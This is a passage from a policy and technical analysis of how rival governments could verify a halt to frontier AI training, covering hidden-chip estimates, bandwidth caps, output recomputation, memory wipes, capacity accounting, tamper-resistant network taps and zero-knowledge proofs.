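Percentages can also mislead, because the same percentage of a larger total means more hidden chips. A state with ten million H100 equivalents that hid the same 5% would have 500,000 of them hidden, and could reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days. Plan A assumes that governments deliberately keep adding compute, and the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* mentions a median estimate of 1.5 million H100 equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection. A project of that size could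 complete the same run in about eight days.

These times assume that the hidden chips work together efficiently and do all of the training. Parshall calculates that spreading them over several sites usually adds little to the compute required. But the second assumption could fail, because declared sites could generate the attempts for a secret reinforcement-learning run. Clymer's essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives an example in which a developer hides 5% of its chips and uses them only to update the weights. The hidden share that a verifier can tolerate therefore depends on how well it monitors the declared sites.

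### How accurate are intelligence estimates?

Clymer also claims in his essay, without giving a reference, that intelligence agencies have historically counted covert assets such as tanks and warheads with a median error of 15%. He expects chips to be easier to count than missiles, but thinks it would still be hard to tell whether China had moved 5% of its compute to secret data centres.

Testing the claim would require comparing many past estimates with the true numbers. Those numbers are often still secret, and weapons that nobody ever discovered would be missing from the comparison, which would make the agencies look better than they are. Inquiries and journalists concentrate on failures, which has the opposite effect. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, concludes that judging an analysis can be as difficult as producing it.

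Errors in individual cases have been much larger than 15%. FAS's *DIA Estimates For Chinese Nuclear Warheads* describes a brief from the 1980s in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency put China's arsenal at 150 to 160 warheads in the text and 360 in a table. The Washington Times (2005) reported that American agencies missed an entire class of Chinese submarine until photographs appeared on the internet. Other apparent failures may not be real. Researchers using commercial satellite images revealed new Chinese missile silos to the public, but Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* argues that the American military probably knew about them already and kept quiet to protect its sources.

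A few bad cases do not refute the claim that the median error is 15%, since half of all errors could be smaller than that while others were enormous. The figure might be about right for large weapons that satellites can count, but nobody should base a treaty on it without a source. Even if it is correct, a median describes the typical error, and a verifier also has to worry about the large ones.

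According to research described by Good Authority, intelligence agencies may rarely make large mistakes about other countries' nuclear programmes, but since the 1960s they have underestimated progress ten times as often as they have exaggerated it. If the same is true of chips, a verifier should treat its best estimate of a rival's hidden compute as closer to a minimum than a midpoint.

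## How can inspectors tell inference from training at a declared site?

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are doing. Training and inference consist largely of the same arithmetic, so a busy server looks much the same either way. The clearest physical difference is how much data the servers exchange.

In conventional training, thousands of chips process different examples at the same time. At the end of each round they combine their results into one update to the weights, and each server may have to send and receive many gigabytes before the next round can start. Servers doing inference exchange little besides text.

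In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer puts the speed of the fast cables between racks (cabinets of servers) at about 400 gigabytes per second. Text enters a rack that does inference at an average of about 20 kilobytes per second, which is 20 million times slower. He examines five measures that governments could add to existing data centres to take advantage of this gap: removing the fast cables, capping the data rate, rerunning a sample of the outputs, wiping the servers' memory, and checking that declared work accounts for the servers' full capacity.

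### Removing fast cables

The simplest measure is to replace the fast cables with copper ones that carry about 100 megabytes per second (MB/s), roughly the speed of a good internet connection. Inspectors can confirm the change by looking at the racks, and Clymer thinks governments could do this securely with a year's notice.

The table shows how long a 10 GB update would take to send at different speeds. He estimates that a strong model needs at least thousands of training rounds, one after another, so the last column assumes 10,000.

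| Connection | Speed | One 10 GB update | 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast cable between racks | 400 GB/s | 0.025 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Ordinary cable | 100 MB/s | 100 seconds | 12 days |
| Capped connection | 100 KB/s | 28 hours | 32 years |

Removing the cables would add only about 12 days to this run, a minor delay in a project that lasts months, but a cap of 100 KB/s would make the same training method unworkable.

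Slow connections between racks would make little difference to customers if the model they use fits inside one rack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. Operators of larger models would have to rewrite the software that spreads the work over several racks. Large scientific simulations also need fast connections, so they would have to run at sites with other checks.

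### Capping the data rate

To enforce a cap, technicians would fit a simple device to each rack's connections that measures how much data passes. Clymer bases his figure of 100 KB/s on Google, which had roughly three million H100 equivalents in late 2025. At 100 to a rack, that is 30,000 racks. Google was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, tokens being the word fragments that language models read and write. The average load is then

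480 trillion tokens ÷ 30,000 racks = 16 billion tokens per rack per month

16 billion tokens ÷ 2.6 million seconds ≈ 6,200 tokens per second per rack

A token is three or four bytes of text, so each rack takes in about 20 KB/s. (The essay misprints the token figure as 12 billion per second, but its 20 KB/s result is right.) Output is probably smaller, so a cap of 100 KB/s in each direction allows about five times the average traffic.

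That margin is smaller than it looks. Google was also using some of its chips for training, so the racks that served customers must have handled more traffic than the average. Demand also varies over the day. If a third of the racks served customers and traffic peaked at twice its usual level (both invented figures), a busy rack would need 120 KB/s. Negotiators would need real measurements before choosing a number. Cankaya, a MIRI researcher, lists the make-up of traffic at AI data centres as an open question in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*.

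How much the cap would affect users depends on what they send. A chatbot would work normally, but one high-definition video at 5 megabits per second uses 625 KB/s, more than six times the cap for a whole rack. Services that generate video, or agents that work from screenshots, would need a higher cap and therefore stricter checks of another kind.

A bandwidth cap also slows model loading. At 100 KB/s, a 3 GB file takes more than eight hours to load and a 1,000 GB model takes about 116 days. Operators would therefore need a separate fast channel for approved models, and the verifier would have to make sure nothing else came through it.

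Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a version that uses caps but no recomputation. It divides a data centre into small groups of chips, limits the traffic per chip, and sends each customer's request to a randomly chosen group. Random routing makes it harder to coordinate a training run across the groups. Nobody has to read the traffic, which is a considerable advantage for privacy.

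Devices at the boundary of a data centre should also be cheap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that their upfront cost is less than 0.01% of the site's, because relatively little data crosses that boundary. Monitoring the much heavier traffic inside is harder. In either place, a cap shows how much data passed, but not whether it was a customer's answer or part of a training run.

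### Rerunning a sample of the outputs

Inspectors can check whether a site is running only its declared inference by recomputing some of it. The operator first declares which model and software it is running. Network taps record the inputs and outputs, and the verifier later runs the declared model on a random sample of the recorded inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs. If they match, the sampled outputs depend only on the declared model and the recorded inputs, so the servers cannot have mixed in data from an undeclared job.

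In practice, an honest operator and an honest verifier often get different results. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

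An AI chip does many additions, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests it is handling at once. Changing the order changes how the results are rounded, usually by a tiny amount. But when two candidate tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same question through the same model produced 80 different answers, even though the software was set to choose the top-scoring token every time.

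*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to distinguish this numerical noise from a real change to the model, based on how the software picks each token. A language model scores every possible next token. The software adds a random number to each score to vary the answers, then picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers all come from a seed, a starting value that the operator can record. A verifier with the same seed adds the same random numbers, so it should nearly always pick the same token.

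When the choices differ, the verifier measures by how much:

gap = (verifier's highest total) − (verifier's total for the operator's token)

Rounding could plausibly explain a gap of 0.02 between totals of 7.30 and 7.28, but it is much less likely to explain a gap of 3.20 between totals of 7.30 and 4.10. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens, counting a match as zero, and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

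The checker works through the operator's text instead of writing its own, so one mismatch does not spoil the rest of the comparison. This also lets it check many tokens in parallel, typically three to five times faster than generating them.

The researchers tested the method on three openly available models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They ran each model in nine configurations on 2,000 prompts, which gave about a million tokens per configuration. One configuration was the reference. Four were legitimate variations that used different chips, different software or a different way of dividing the model between chips. Each of the other four contained one deliberate error.

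When operators were honest, more than 98% of their tokens exactly matched the verifier's. The table gives the results for the largest model, which was the hardest to check. Each number is the probability that the test rates a faulty batch of text as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Deliberate error | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
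|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Working memory compressed to 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Randomness raised by a tenth | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

These are good results for verifying a halt. A compressed copy is much closer to the original than a newly trained model would usually be, so the method should detect a substituted model quickly. The method struggled to detect slightly more randomness, but that error leaves the weights unchanged and matters least to an inspector. It reliably detected even that error when the verifier used the same chips and software as the operator.

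The method depends on knowing the operator's software. With the largest model, one legitimate program produced a bigger average gap (0.06) than 4-bit compression did (0.05), and the researchers left that program out of their main comparison. They also tested five companies that sell access to the same public model, and found that two matched their advertised configurations and three did not. In at least two of those three cases, an older conversation template probably explained much of the difference. A mismatch therefore shows that something differs from the declaration, but inspectors would still have to find out what.

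Karvonen and colleagues also compared short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and detected 4-bit compression from only two tokens. Operators would have to record those fingerprints during inference. The researchers designed both methods mainly for customers who want to check a supplier, and have not tested them against a government that wants to defeat them. Both methods require the model's weights, which a rival government would not hand over willingly.

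### From close matches to exact ones

A verifier that recomputes a site's output but tolerates rounding noise cannot fully explain all of it. Clymer puts the unexplained share at about 1% in current prototypes. In the worst case, all of that share could carry undeclared data, so he treats recomputation as a tighter cap on such data. If output is limited to 100 KB/s, the cap would be 1 KB/s, and a 10 GB update would take 116 days to send instead of 28 hours.

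Most of that noise may be avoidable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran a range of models repeatedly and found that the results matched to the last bit when the runs used the same type of chip, software, number format, way of dividing the model between chips, and number of requests handled together. The exceptions came from a few routines, now rare in modern software, that add numbers in whatever order the chip finishes them.

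Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so an operator would need to log only that one extra number each time the model runs. Customers would notice no slowdown. Alternatively, the operator could force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. This reduced output by about 20% in an early version, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal losses from its own version.

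The verifier may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia chips, and confirmed that it could reproduce a complete pass through a model with four billion weights. Each government could check the other's work on processors it trusts. The program is slow, and much larger models would need a faster version.

Exact matching would make sampling much more powerful, because any mismatch would be evidence of a false declaration or a fault. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.01% of outputs are false, a verifier would need about 30,000 random samples, all matching. At 1,000 tokens each and a few dollars per million tokens, generating them would cost around $100. Even if the imitation program cost a thousand times as much to run, the expense would be small for a large data centre.

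*Sable* (2026) instead has the operator supply a mathematical proof that the model produced an output exactly as declared. The system can generate a proof for a sequence of 16,384 tokens on a single AI chip (GPU). Generating a proof is still much slower than ordinary inference, but a verifier would request proofs for only a small sample of outputs.

### Wiping the memory

Each round of training starts from the weights that earlier rounds changed. If the operator regularly erases everything on the servers and reloads only the approved model, any secret training progress stored there is lost.

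The verifier needs proof that the memory is empty. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the server fills its memory with numbers that take a long time to calculate, each depending on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows enough time to look them up but not to recalculate them, so a server that has kept something else in that space misses the deadline.

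In Amodo's tests, the main processor could do about 40.9 million steps of the calculation per second, or 40,900 in the one millisecond allowed for a reply. The company therefore designed the sequence so that recovering a missing number would take at least 65,536 steps.

Wiping is slow on current equipment. Amodo Design estimates from measurements on an H200 server that wiping the main memory of a GB200 tray, one unit in a rack of newer Nvidia hardware, would take 43 minutes. Disks take much longer. A 1 TB drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 MB/s averaged about 160 MiB/s and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill, so the 15 TB in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. Keeping the disks outside the monitored racks would avoid most of this delay, and Amodo plans to study layouts that do so.

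Wiping the servers affects users by interrupting service. One 43-minute wipe a day would take up 3% of the servers' time, which would be manageable for most services. A wipe every hour would leave only 17 minutes of each hour for customers.

The wipe also has to leave some memory intact, because the server needs an operating system to carry it out. Clymer calculates that to rule out a hidden 1 GB model in a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB each, inspectors must account for all but 0.005% of the memory. Amodo erased more than 1,900 MB (about 95%) of the 2 GB of main memory on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer. It expects to leave less than 1 GiB unerased on larger systems, which would be close to what Clymer's example requires. The company has not yet worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches.

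### Accounting for all the capacity

Recomputation can show that declared work took place, but the same servers might also have done undeclared work. To check, the verifier can estimate how much computing the declared work needed and compare it with the servers' capacity over the same period.

Suppose a rack of 100 chips runs for one hour, providing 100 chip-hours. The verifier reruns a sample of the declared work and estimates that all the declared work would take 92 chip-hours, leaving eight unexplained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the aim as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, and notes that this is difficult with most methods.

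Honest operators will often have unexplained hours because demand falls while their customers sleep. They can fill these hours with proof of work, a set calculation whose answer the verifier can check. This uses up the spare computing power but wastes electricity and wears out chips. With proof of memory, they instead fill the spare memory with random data, as in a wipe, and answer questions about it while the approved model keeps running. The chips may then be idle, but they have no room for a second model. Some memory must stay free for customers' conversations, though, and the amount changes constantly.

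*notes on software based compute usage verification*, a December 2025 research note, works through the mathematics of proof of memory. Its simplest protocol shows that a chip is idle by filling 99% of its memory and rapidly querying the contents. The author had not established whether this would work on an H100. The version for a chip doing useful work relies on cryptographic tools that would slow the computation enormously.

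Cankaya writes in his system overview that, as far as he knows, nobody has shown that a timed question can tell whether data is in one server's memory or its neighbour's. Without such a test, a server could answer with data stored elsewhere.

Estimating the capacity is also hard. Baker and colleagues say that working out the best efficiency a cluster could reach on a given job is an open problem. If better software could do the declared work with 10% less computing than the verifier thinks, the verifier's estimate is off by more computing than many secret projects would need.

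Researchers are also looking for signs of activity that are harder to fake. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) adapts proof of work to AI chips and examines whether the resulting timing and memory patterns reveal how heavily the chips are used. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm of training in a site's electricity use. It relies on simulated data for lack of real measurements, and notes that some other loads can imitate training. A power meter is cheap and reveals few secrets, so it would be a useful extra check if the method works at real sites.

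The December 2025 note suggests that software checks may be unnecessary. The two countries could put the chips in a neutral place, such as Greenland, and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each server together. This would avoid many of the problems above for a limited stock of chips, but it is much harder to imagine for the millions of chips that already serve customers in the two countries.

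### Why reinforcement learning is harder to stop

All five measures are easiest to justify for pre-training, where servers exchange updates constantly. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so limits on communication slow it much less.

Suppose a limit makes the parts of training that need fast communication take ten times as long. If a pre-training run consists entirely of those parts, it also takes ten times as long. If they take up only 10% of the time in a reinforcement-learning run and the rest is unaffected, the run takes 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times as long. These numbers are invented, but the same limit could slow one kind of training severely and another much less. This difference matters more each year as developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

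Clymer concludes that existing prototypes would probably fail for this reason, especially if a government also had hidden compute. He derives three stricter standards and thinks meeting any one of them would make training impractical with current algorithms.

| Measure | Standard required | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work or memory | More than 95% of computation accounted for | No prototype known to Clymer |
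| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | About 43 minutes for a GB200 tray without disks, more than 24 hours with them (Amodo Design) |
| Recomputation | Less than 0.01% of output unexplained | About 1% in prototypes (Clymer); exact matches under controlled conditions (Cankaya) |

Clymer sets the standard at 95% because he assumes a government might hide about 5% of its chips anyway. If no more than another 5% is unexplained at declared sites, cheating there adds little to what the hidden chips can do. The standard for wipes depends on the bandwidth cap. Even 3 GB takes more than eight hours to load, so a wipe every few minutes would erase it long before loading finished. If only 0.01% of output is unexplained, too little undeclared data could leave the servers to support any published reinforcement learning method that Clymer had seen.

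These standards are meant to slow training near the frontier and are too loose to enforce a low limit by themselves. An unexplained 5% of a large data centre could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft within days if those chips could work together freely. A halt with that limit would also need caps on communication between racks.

Clymer first called it an open question whether governments could introduce such checks quickly. After more thought and conversations with others, he wrote in a later edit that developing them on short notice was feasible. He expected prototypes of some within a few months and thought proof of memory and recomputation in particular would probably work.

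The evidence for recomputation supports Clymer. Cankaya's results suggest that most of the 1% comes from inadequate record-keeping, which is much easier to fix than a physical limit. Proof of memory has not yet been demonstrated on the relevant hardware. Wiping current servers every few minutes looks infeasible, even if they have no disks, and Clymer had already doubted that it was practical.

### How long would the tests keep working?

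The communication gap depends on today's training algorithms, and no known law guarantees it will last. Clymer suggests that AI systems might one day learn from each other by exchanging far less data than they do now, much as a person who trips over a shoelace could fill a long video with the experience but convey the lesson in a sentence. If so, bandwidth caps would slow training much less, and the same might be true of frequent wipes.

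He guesses that human researchers would probably need at least a year to find algorithms that work under his stricter standards, if such algorithms exist. AI systems that do research could find them much sooner. He sees no fundamental reason why the checks must hold in that case, though he also thinks training may need a lot of communication however cleverly it is designed. The models that are best at AI research could therefore make the inspections ineffective sooner, which is another reason for a halt to keep them out of use.

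*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is more optimistic. It looks for a difference between inference and training that new algorithms cannot remove. Inference is naturally compartmentalised, meaning roughly that it splits into small, separate pieces. An answer to one customer depends on a fixed model and that customer's text, which is seldom more than a million tokens. But a frontier model's final weights depend on everything in its training, which for a model like DeepSeek-V3 is about 15 trillion tokens, or 15 million times as long as a million-token query.

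The paper argues that a data centre could not pass its tests while carrying out a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to evade them. If the argument holds, inspectors could check a lasting property of the workload rather than how current software happens to behave. That would be a major improvement, but the argument still has to withstand attempts to refute it, and the equipment would have to measure real traffic accurately enough for the tests.

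Restricting communication also does little to stop small experiments. A single rack of 100 H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in a little over a day without communicating with other racks. Clymer warns that developers could keep improving their algorithms by training many small models, even while large runs were impossible. Recomputation and capacity checks could expose those experiments, but only if the checks were accurate enough to detect one rack among thousands.

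He thinks a year's delay could still be valuable. If the first checks took a year to install and then worked for another year, governments would have two years to develop better ones, such as security features built into the chips, which would not depend on training needing more communication than inference.

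## How can a rival check the evidence without seeing the secrets?

To check a single answer by rerunning the model, a verifier needs the customer's text, the model's weights and details of the software. All of these are secrets, and the weights are the most dangerous to lose, because anyone who copies them has the model. Inspections meant to stop an AI race could therefore give one country's best model to its rival. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls this conflict between inspection and secrecy the transparency-security tradeoff and describes it as the central political problem for some agreements on AI.

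One detailed answer is *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper that Naci Cankaya published with MIRI in June 2026. It assumes the worst case, in which the government being checked (the prover) works with all its companies to hide forbidden computing, while the government checking it (the verifier) works with all its companies and some of the world's best hackers to steal weights, code and training data. Cankaya proposes having each country's machines repeat the other's calculations and releasing a result from the building only if the machines agree on it.

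### The path of one record

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot at a declared site to translate a letter. A gateway decrypts the request, which then passes through a network tap on its way to the AI chips. The tap copies the data with an optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light travels down each. A splitter contains no electronics, so inspectors from both countries can check it with a microscope.

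A processor attached to the tap calculates a hash of the request, and later of the translation. The verifier receives only these hashes, which serve as cryptographic commitments. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and finding a second text with the same hash is infeasible, so the prover can't later replace an incriminating record with an innocent one. The verifier also can't work backwards from a hash to the text.

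The verifier could still try to guess the text behind a hash. Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time, and a model has only about 200,000 possible tokens, so the verifier could hash them all in advance and look up each hash as it arrived. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate how much text each hash must cover to prevent this. A specialised chip could compute about 5 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, that is enough to guess almost any sequence of up to seven tokens. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or calculating one hash for many messages.

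The prover also needs to know that the hashing processor, which the verifier supplied, sends out only hashes. The processor might add stolen text to the hashes or encode it in the time between them. A second splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the processor sends, which the prover compares with hashes it has calculated itself. The hashes then pass through one of the prover's devices, which resends them on a different schedule to erase any message hidden in their timing. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this device has not altered the hashes.

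Traffic leaving the data centre needs similar cleaning, because the prover might use it to smuggle out the results of a secret job. For example, a computer can often choose the port number of an internet connection freely. Choosing between ports 5000 and 5001 conveys one bit, so 1,000 connections per second could leak about 10 MB a day. A device called an active warden overwrites fields like the port number with random numbers.

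Neither country would let the other choose those numbers, so they choose together. Each commits to a string of bits, and both then reveal their strings. The warden writes 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If the strings are 1011 and 0110, the result is 1101. Nobody can predict the result as long as at least one country chose its bits at random.

The prover stores the original request and translation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 H100-generation chips would store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. This is less than 1% of the site's cost, and compression would reduce the storage cost. The prover also writes a manifest, which lists what each group of hashes is supposed to represent.

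Later, the verifier happens to pick the hash of the translation and demands the data it was computed from. The prover couldn't have known which records the verifier would choose, so it had to keep them all intact. If it can't produce data that match the hash, it fails the check.

The original then goes into an isolated evaluation environment inside the prover's building, so confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The environment contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster confirms the hash, reruns the translation and checks that the model is on the approved list. Their results must match before anything leaves the environment. The verifier's cluster prevents the prover from faking a pass, and the comparison prevents the verifier's cluster from hiding confidential data in its output. If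 the checks pass and the results match, the verifier learns only that the record passed.

Arms control has a precedent for this last step. A system called CIVET analyses radiation measurements from nuclear warheads on simple, inspectable hardware and shows inspectors only a yes or no. Rerunning an AI model is a much more complicated calculation, so the evaluation environment has more potential weaknesses for attackers to exploit.

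### How many records must the verifier check?

If a fraction *f* of the records is illicit and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the probability of missing every illicit one is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well for ten billion records as for ten million. For 95% confidence, the verifier needs roughly 3/*f* checks.

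| Records checked | Chance of catching a 1% illicit share | Chance of catching a 0.1% illicit share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | more than 99.99% |

The chance of detection also grows as checks accumulate. A verifier who makes 300 checks a day has a 26% chance of catching a 0.1% illicit share on the first day and a 95% chance within ten days.

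The formula assumes that a check always exposes an illicit record and that the tap captured every record. The second assumption is hard to guarantee because a hidden radio transmitter, or signals sent along the power lines, could carry data past the tap. Cankaya would use sensors, jamming and power-line filters to limit such leaks, and thinks keeping them below a few kilobits per second is much more achievable than stopping them entirely. That may be enough, because at one kilobit per second a 1 TB model would take about 250 years to leak.

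The chatbot's permitted answers are a much larger channel. If the verifier tolerates small rounding differences when it reruns an answer, the prover can encode a message by choosing between slightly different answers. Cankaya and colleagues put the capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days. Requiring reruns to match exactly would close this channel.

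One commenter on the working paper objected that exact reruns would force operators to freeze all their software or keep re-testing it. Cankaya replied that most inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, which is enough for a site that is only allowed to do inference.

Better reruns would still miss a secret training run that sends nothing out of the data centre, because it leaves no record at the boundary. The tap makes the finished model difficult to remove, but the prover could leave it inside until the agreement ended. Capacity checks and memory wipes are therefore still necessary.

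### Why the two countries can't share a trusted chip

This system would be much simpler if both governments trusted a single chip to do the checking, but it is hard to prove that such a chip contains nothing hidden. Researchers have built sabotaged chips by changing only the traces of impurities that control how the silicon conducts. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so the sabotage is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

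Inspectors can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph each layer, but this destroys the chip. They could do this to a random sample, and Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that the method might catch even subtle sabotage. Inspectors would still have to show that the published design was free of deliberate flaws. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford study, concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, carried out by neutral bodies, with the strictest for the most important chips.

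The record of nuclear arms control is discouraging too. According to Cankaya, specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. AI chips are among the most complex objects made. The United States would have to trust Huawei's chips and China would have to trust Nvidia's, and each would suspect the other's government had influenced the design.

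### Comparing the alternatives

The table compares five ways to produce or examine evidence without such a chip. The 10% figure is a vendor's own estimate from a 2025 talk, *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*. Cankaya estimated the cost of the taps, and the proof time comes from a system called zkLLM.

| Approach | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates from the AI chips | About 10% of the computing cost, and far more if governments must replace insecure chips | Available now, but a government could probably break it |
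| Duplicate devices from separate supply chains | Less than 0.01% of a site's cost for taps at its boundary, plus storage and evaluation clusters | Most parts exist, but nobody has built the whole system |
| Jointly verified data centre | A secure building that both governments set up, guard and maintain | Design stage |
| Analogue sensors | One per rack for rough readings, or one per chip (millions of devices) for precise ones | Simple sensors exist, but the analysis is unsolved |
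| Zero-knowledge proofs | 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model | Researchers have demonstrated it on models of modest size |

**Certificates from the chips** are the most direct evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes two existing features. Attestation lets a chip prove that it is a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates. Confidential computing keeps data secret while the chip processes it and can show outsiders which code is running. The UK AI Security Institute has already used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to test AI models confidentially.

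To verify a halt, the chip would have to certify every job. Baker and colleagues suggest that it keep a running count in memory that the owner can't alter. If the count reached 5,000 and the owner produced only 4,990 certificates, the verifier would know that ten were missing. But this depends on a secret key inside a chip that one side probably designed and the prover physically controls. The same feature is much more convincing between a company and its customer, because both usually trust the manufacturer.

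**Duplicate devices** avoid that problem because each country relies on its own, with different parts and software. FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, suit the taps best because a saboteur at the factory can't know what the final circuit will be. Stock exchanges already use them to record trades, and the Frankfurt exchange has 60 such devices.

Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which a country might have to buy from a supplier it distrusts. Cankaya would have a small trusted computer control them. It would give the fast chips the model and the customer's request but withhold the answer the prover claims to have produced. A sabotaged chip couldn't copy the expected answer, so it would have to do the calculation. The trusted computer would then compare the two answers itself, a task simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.

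This approach seems best suited to a halt that must start soon, because it works with existing AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Engineers must still work out how to install the equipment securely, how to power it without creating another way for information to leak, and how a device can raise an alarm that neither side can block or fake.

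**A jointly verified data centre** would do the evaluation at a neutral site instead of in the prover's building. Harack and colleagues describe a design for one in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The prover sends encrypted records, and the commitments show that they are the right ones. The verifier sends tests, which are kept secret so that the prover can't rehearse for them. The site runs the tests on the records and releases only the results, so the verifier can't see the records.

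Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals could guard a site like this. The verifier would supply and operate the computers in an inner room, while the prover would control the space around it, block radio signals and search people as they left. A single building is easier to protect than an evaluation room at every data centre. However, sensitive data would have to travel to it, and a successful attack could expose secrets from many sites at once. The building's location would also be contentious, because the host could seize it if the agreement collapsed. Harack and colleagues say that a realistic plan for building such a site is among the most valuable topics for further research.

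**Analogue sensors** are the least intrusive option, because a power meter cannot record a customer's text or a model's weights. But to interpret the readings, the verifier must work out how much power the declared work should have used, which requires confidential details of the model and software. Sensor readings, like data from taps, must therefore be analysed in a secure place. Sensors are a useful second check that the taps have not missed a large secret job.

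**Zero-knowledge proofs** would replace the evaluation room with mathematics. The prover shows that it knows some secret *w* for which

C(*x*, *w*) = *y*

where *x* is the request, *y* is the answer, *w* includes the model's weights, and C is the calculation that the model performs. The proof reveals nothing about *w* beyond what *x* and *y* already imply. In a halt, the request and the answer could themselves be secret, in which case the proof would refer to their commitments. The verifier would need no computer anywhere near the weights.

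Each proof takes one chip 803 seconds to generate, but random sampling limits how many are needed. In a day, 100 chips can generate about 10,800 proofs. If none failed, they would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of that day's inference was illicit. Those 100 chips would make up 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same assurance, if proving time keeps rising with the square root of model size. No one has tested that trend at the scale of frontier models.

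Most proof systems also require the model's design to be public, though not its weights. They work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips round decimals at every step, so a proof may not match the original answer exactly. In June 2026, Cankaya considered reproducing that rounding inside a proof an open problem. Proofs may at least become faster to produce. Sheybani, Ahmed and colleagues surveyed 25 open-source proof systems and named faster hardware as the most promising near-term improvement, citing designs that cut proof time by a factor of 10 to 100. Even perfect proofs would not replace the taps, because a proof about one record gives no information about records that the prover left out.

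### Telling a fault from a violation

Failures are common in large data centres. Unexpected problems interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 failures a day. A prover could fake some of these to send signals, but Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 96 failures could convey only about one kilobit a day, which an agreement can tolerate.

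A failed check is more serious, and how it fails helps identify the cause. In Cankaya's design, the prover fails outright if the original is missing or doesn't match its hash. If the original matches but the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the model, recorded the wrong software settings or had a faulty chip. If the evaluation clusters disagree with each other, the problem may lie in one of them, so they release no result and the parties investigate.

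Investigators can then look for patterns in the errors. A random error in the evaluation should disappear when they repeat the check, and a broken chip should produce errors on one server. Errors that recur on many servers for the same customer or at the same hour of the night are harder to explain innocently.

The verifier can also look for cheating in the overall failure rate. Suppose it makes 10,000 checks a day and tests have shown that one honest record in 10,000 fails because of a fault (both figures are invented). The verifier should then expect about 30 failures a month. If another 0.03% of records were illicit, it would see about 120, far more than chance could explain. A careful cheat might limit illicit records to 0.002%, adding only six failures a month, which the verifier could easily mistake for chance. But at a site with 100,000 chips, that share of the work is equivalent to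 two chips, much too little for a forbidden training run.

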